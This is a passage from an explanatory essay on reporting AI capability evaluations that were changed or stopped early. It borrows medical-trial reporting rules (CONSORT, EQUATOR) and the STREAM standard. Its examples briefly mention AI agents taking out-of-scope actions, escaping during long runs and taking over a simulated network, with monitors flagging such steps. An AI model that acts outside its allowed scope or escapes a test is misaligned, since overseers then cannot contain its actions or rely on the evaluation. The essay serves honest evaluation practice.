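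Preregistration makes this harder. Researchers record their main question, measure and planned analysis before they see the data, either in a public register or with a credible outsider. They can still change the plan, but they should date and explain each change. The *CONSORT 2010 Statement* began requiring researchers to report changes to outcomes because they had often ignored the ones they had planned. The 2025 version also covers analyses that were not in the original plan.

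Some protocol changes are reasonable. The EQUATOR Network gives the example of a trial designed to count deaths, in which fewer patients were dying than expected. The trial's steering committee added hospital admissions for heart problems to the main outcomes. The analysis that prompted this was masked, so it did not reveal which treatment was doing better. In an eczema trial, researchers increased the target from 200 to 303 participants after outside evidence suggested that smaller improvements mattered to patients.

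Evaluators can also plan possible changes in advance. They could preregister both an open-internet test and a sealed one, with a rule to switch to the sealed test after any contact with an outside system. Readers would then know that nobody had designed the second test around the results of the first.

### Was the change made for safety?

The same change can be a sincere precaution or a way to avoid a bad result. If a developer cuts the maximum length of a run from 30 hours to 10, agents have less time to escape but also to complete the task. An outsider can't tell from the new protocol which effect the developer wanted.

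The order of events is much more informative. Suppose a monitor detects an out-of-scope action in hour 25 of a run on Tuesday, and the test pauses within minutes. On Wednesday, a manager who hasn't seen any scores approves the shorter limit for every model. That looks like a safety decision. It would look much worse if the team had opened the results on Tuesday, found the model above the threshold for extra safeguards, and then shortened its runs, citing an alert from the previous month.

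To tell these cases apart, an outsider needs to see:

- the original plan and any stopping rule, with proof of their dates
- the alert or complaint that prompted the change, and the time of the pause
- the name or role of the person who decided, and which scores that person had seen
- the results up to that point, in a copy that the developer can't alter
- the models to which the change applied.

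The developer can give the plan and early results to an independent organisation in confidence. If the files are too sensitive to share, the developer can instead hand over a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. The fingerprint proves only that the file existed in that form, so someone independent still has to check that the alert was real.

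CONSORT asks for much of the same information in medicine. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says that researchers should state who decided to continue, stop or modify the trial, and whether that person knew which patients were receiving the treatment. EQUATOR Network's *23b. Reasons for stopping recruitment* adds that they should disclose the funder's part in the decision. But of 143 trials that stopped early because the treatment seemed to work, 48 did not report whether a stopping rule had informed the decision.

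Stopping a test early can bias its results even when the reason for stopping is good. The EQUATOR Network explains that stopping is unlikely to distort a result when the reason is unrelated to that result, as when one vaccine trial stopped in January 2000 because of a supply problem. A safety stop in a cyber test is rarely independent of the result, because the difficulty of the task can affect both whether an agent succeeds and whether it goes out of scope. Evaluators therefore still have to report what happened to the missing runs.

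### Which claims survive?

A genuine success remains a lower bound on what the model can do, even if the protocol later changes. If the model takes over a simulated network in run 3 and the evaluators stop the test in run 4, they still know that it can take over that network. They know less about other networks. Barnett and Thiergart caution that it is unclear how well a capability carries over from one setting to another.

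After an early stop, the model's success rate is harder to establish. If the true rate is 20% and evaluators always stop at the first success, the observed rate will be 100% when that success comes on the first run and 10% when it comes on the tenth. Averaged over many such tests, the observed rate would be about 40%, twice the true rate. Similarly, among the 143 medical trials, those that stopped after the fewest events reported the largest benefits.

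Changing or stopping an evaluation most weakens the claim that a model lacks a capability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that even a completed evaluation can't establish this. If so, a halted or narrowed one provides even weaker evidence for it.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) accept that a very poor score on an easy test can be strong evidence against a capability. They ask evaluators to state the "rule out" score and whether they set it in advance. In their example, a model that scores below 60% on multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems probably can't give expert help with real ones. This seems right for a clearly weak model, but the inference still depends on how hard the evaluators tried to get its best answers.

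A stopped test can sometimes still show that a model's score would have been low enough to rule out a dangerous capability. Suppose evaluators halt a 48-question test after 30 questions because the answers have become too hazardous. If the model got 15 right, its score so far is 50%, but it could have reached 69% by answering the rest correctly, so the evaluators can't rule out a high score. If they had instead stopped after 40 questions with only 5 right, the highest possible score would be 27%, low enough that the missing answers wouldn't change the conclusion.

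### What a report should state

Several of STREAM's 28 criteria apply directly to a changed test. They cover which safeguards were active, how many runs the evaluators conducted, how uncertain the results are, and whether they tried other conditions. Evaluators who used only some of the questions should explain how they selected them. They can also change a preregistered interpretation, as long as they acknowledge the change.

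But none of the 28 criteria specifically asks about halted runs or changes to the protocol during a test. STREAM is also limited to chemical and biological benchmarks, although McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. It assesses only the reporting, so a badly designed test could still meet every criterion. Combining it with the medical rules would give a fuller standard, under which a report would state:

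1. The original question, main measure and danger threshold, and when and where the evaluators recorded them.
2. Each change to the protocol, with its date, its reason, who approved it and which results they had seen.
3. The number of runs planned, started, finished and stopped, with the reasons for stopping, broken down by task.
4. The success rate with stopped runs counted as failures, dropped and counted as successes, and which of these the plan had specified.
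5. The results from before and after each change, kept separate.
6. The safeguards, tools, internet access and time limit in each version.
7. The capabilities that the evaluators no longer tested, and what they conclude about each.

Some of this information could reveal a victim's identity or a hazardous method. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave it out of the public report and give it to an independent organisation, such as a government institute, which can then confirm what it has seen. Developers should rarely need to withhold the number of runs.

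For the invented test with 100 runs, most of the necessary information fits in a few lines:

> The evaluators planned 150 runs and started 100. Of those, 40 succeeded, 40 failed, and 20 were stopped for out-of-scope actions, including 14 on the two hardest tasks. The success rate is 40% under the planned rule, which counts stopped runs as failures. It would be 50% without the stopped runs, and 60% if all of them had succeeded. The evaluators cancelled the last 50 runs after a safety alert on 3 March, before anyone had compared the scores with the threshold. They draw no conclusion about the model's limits on the two hardest tasks.
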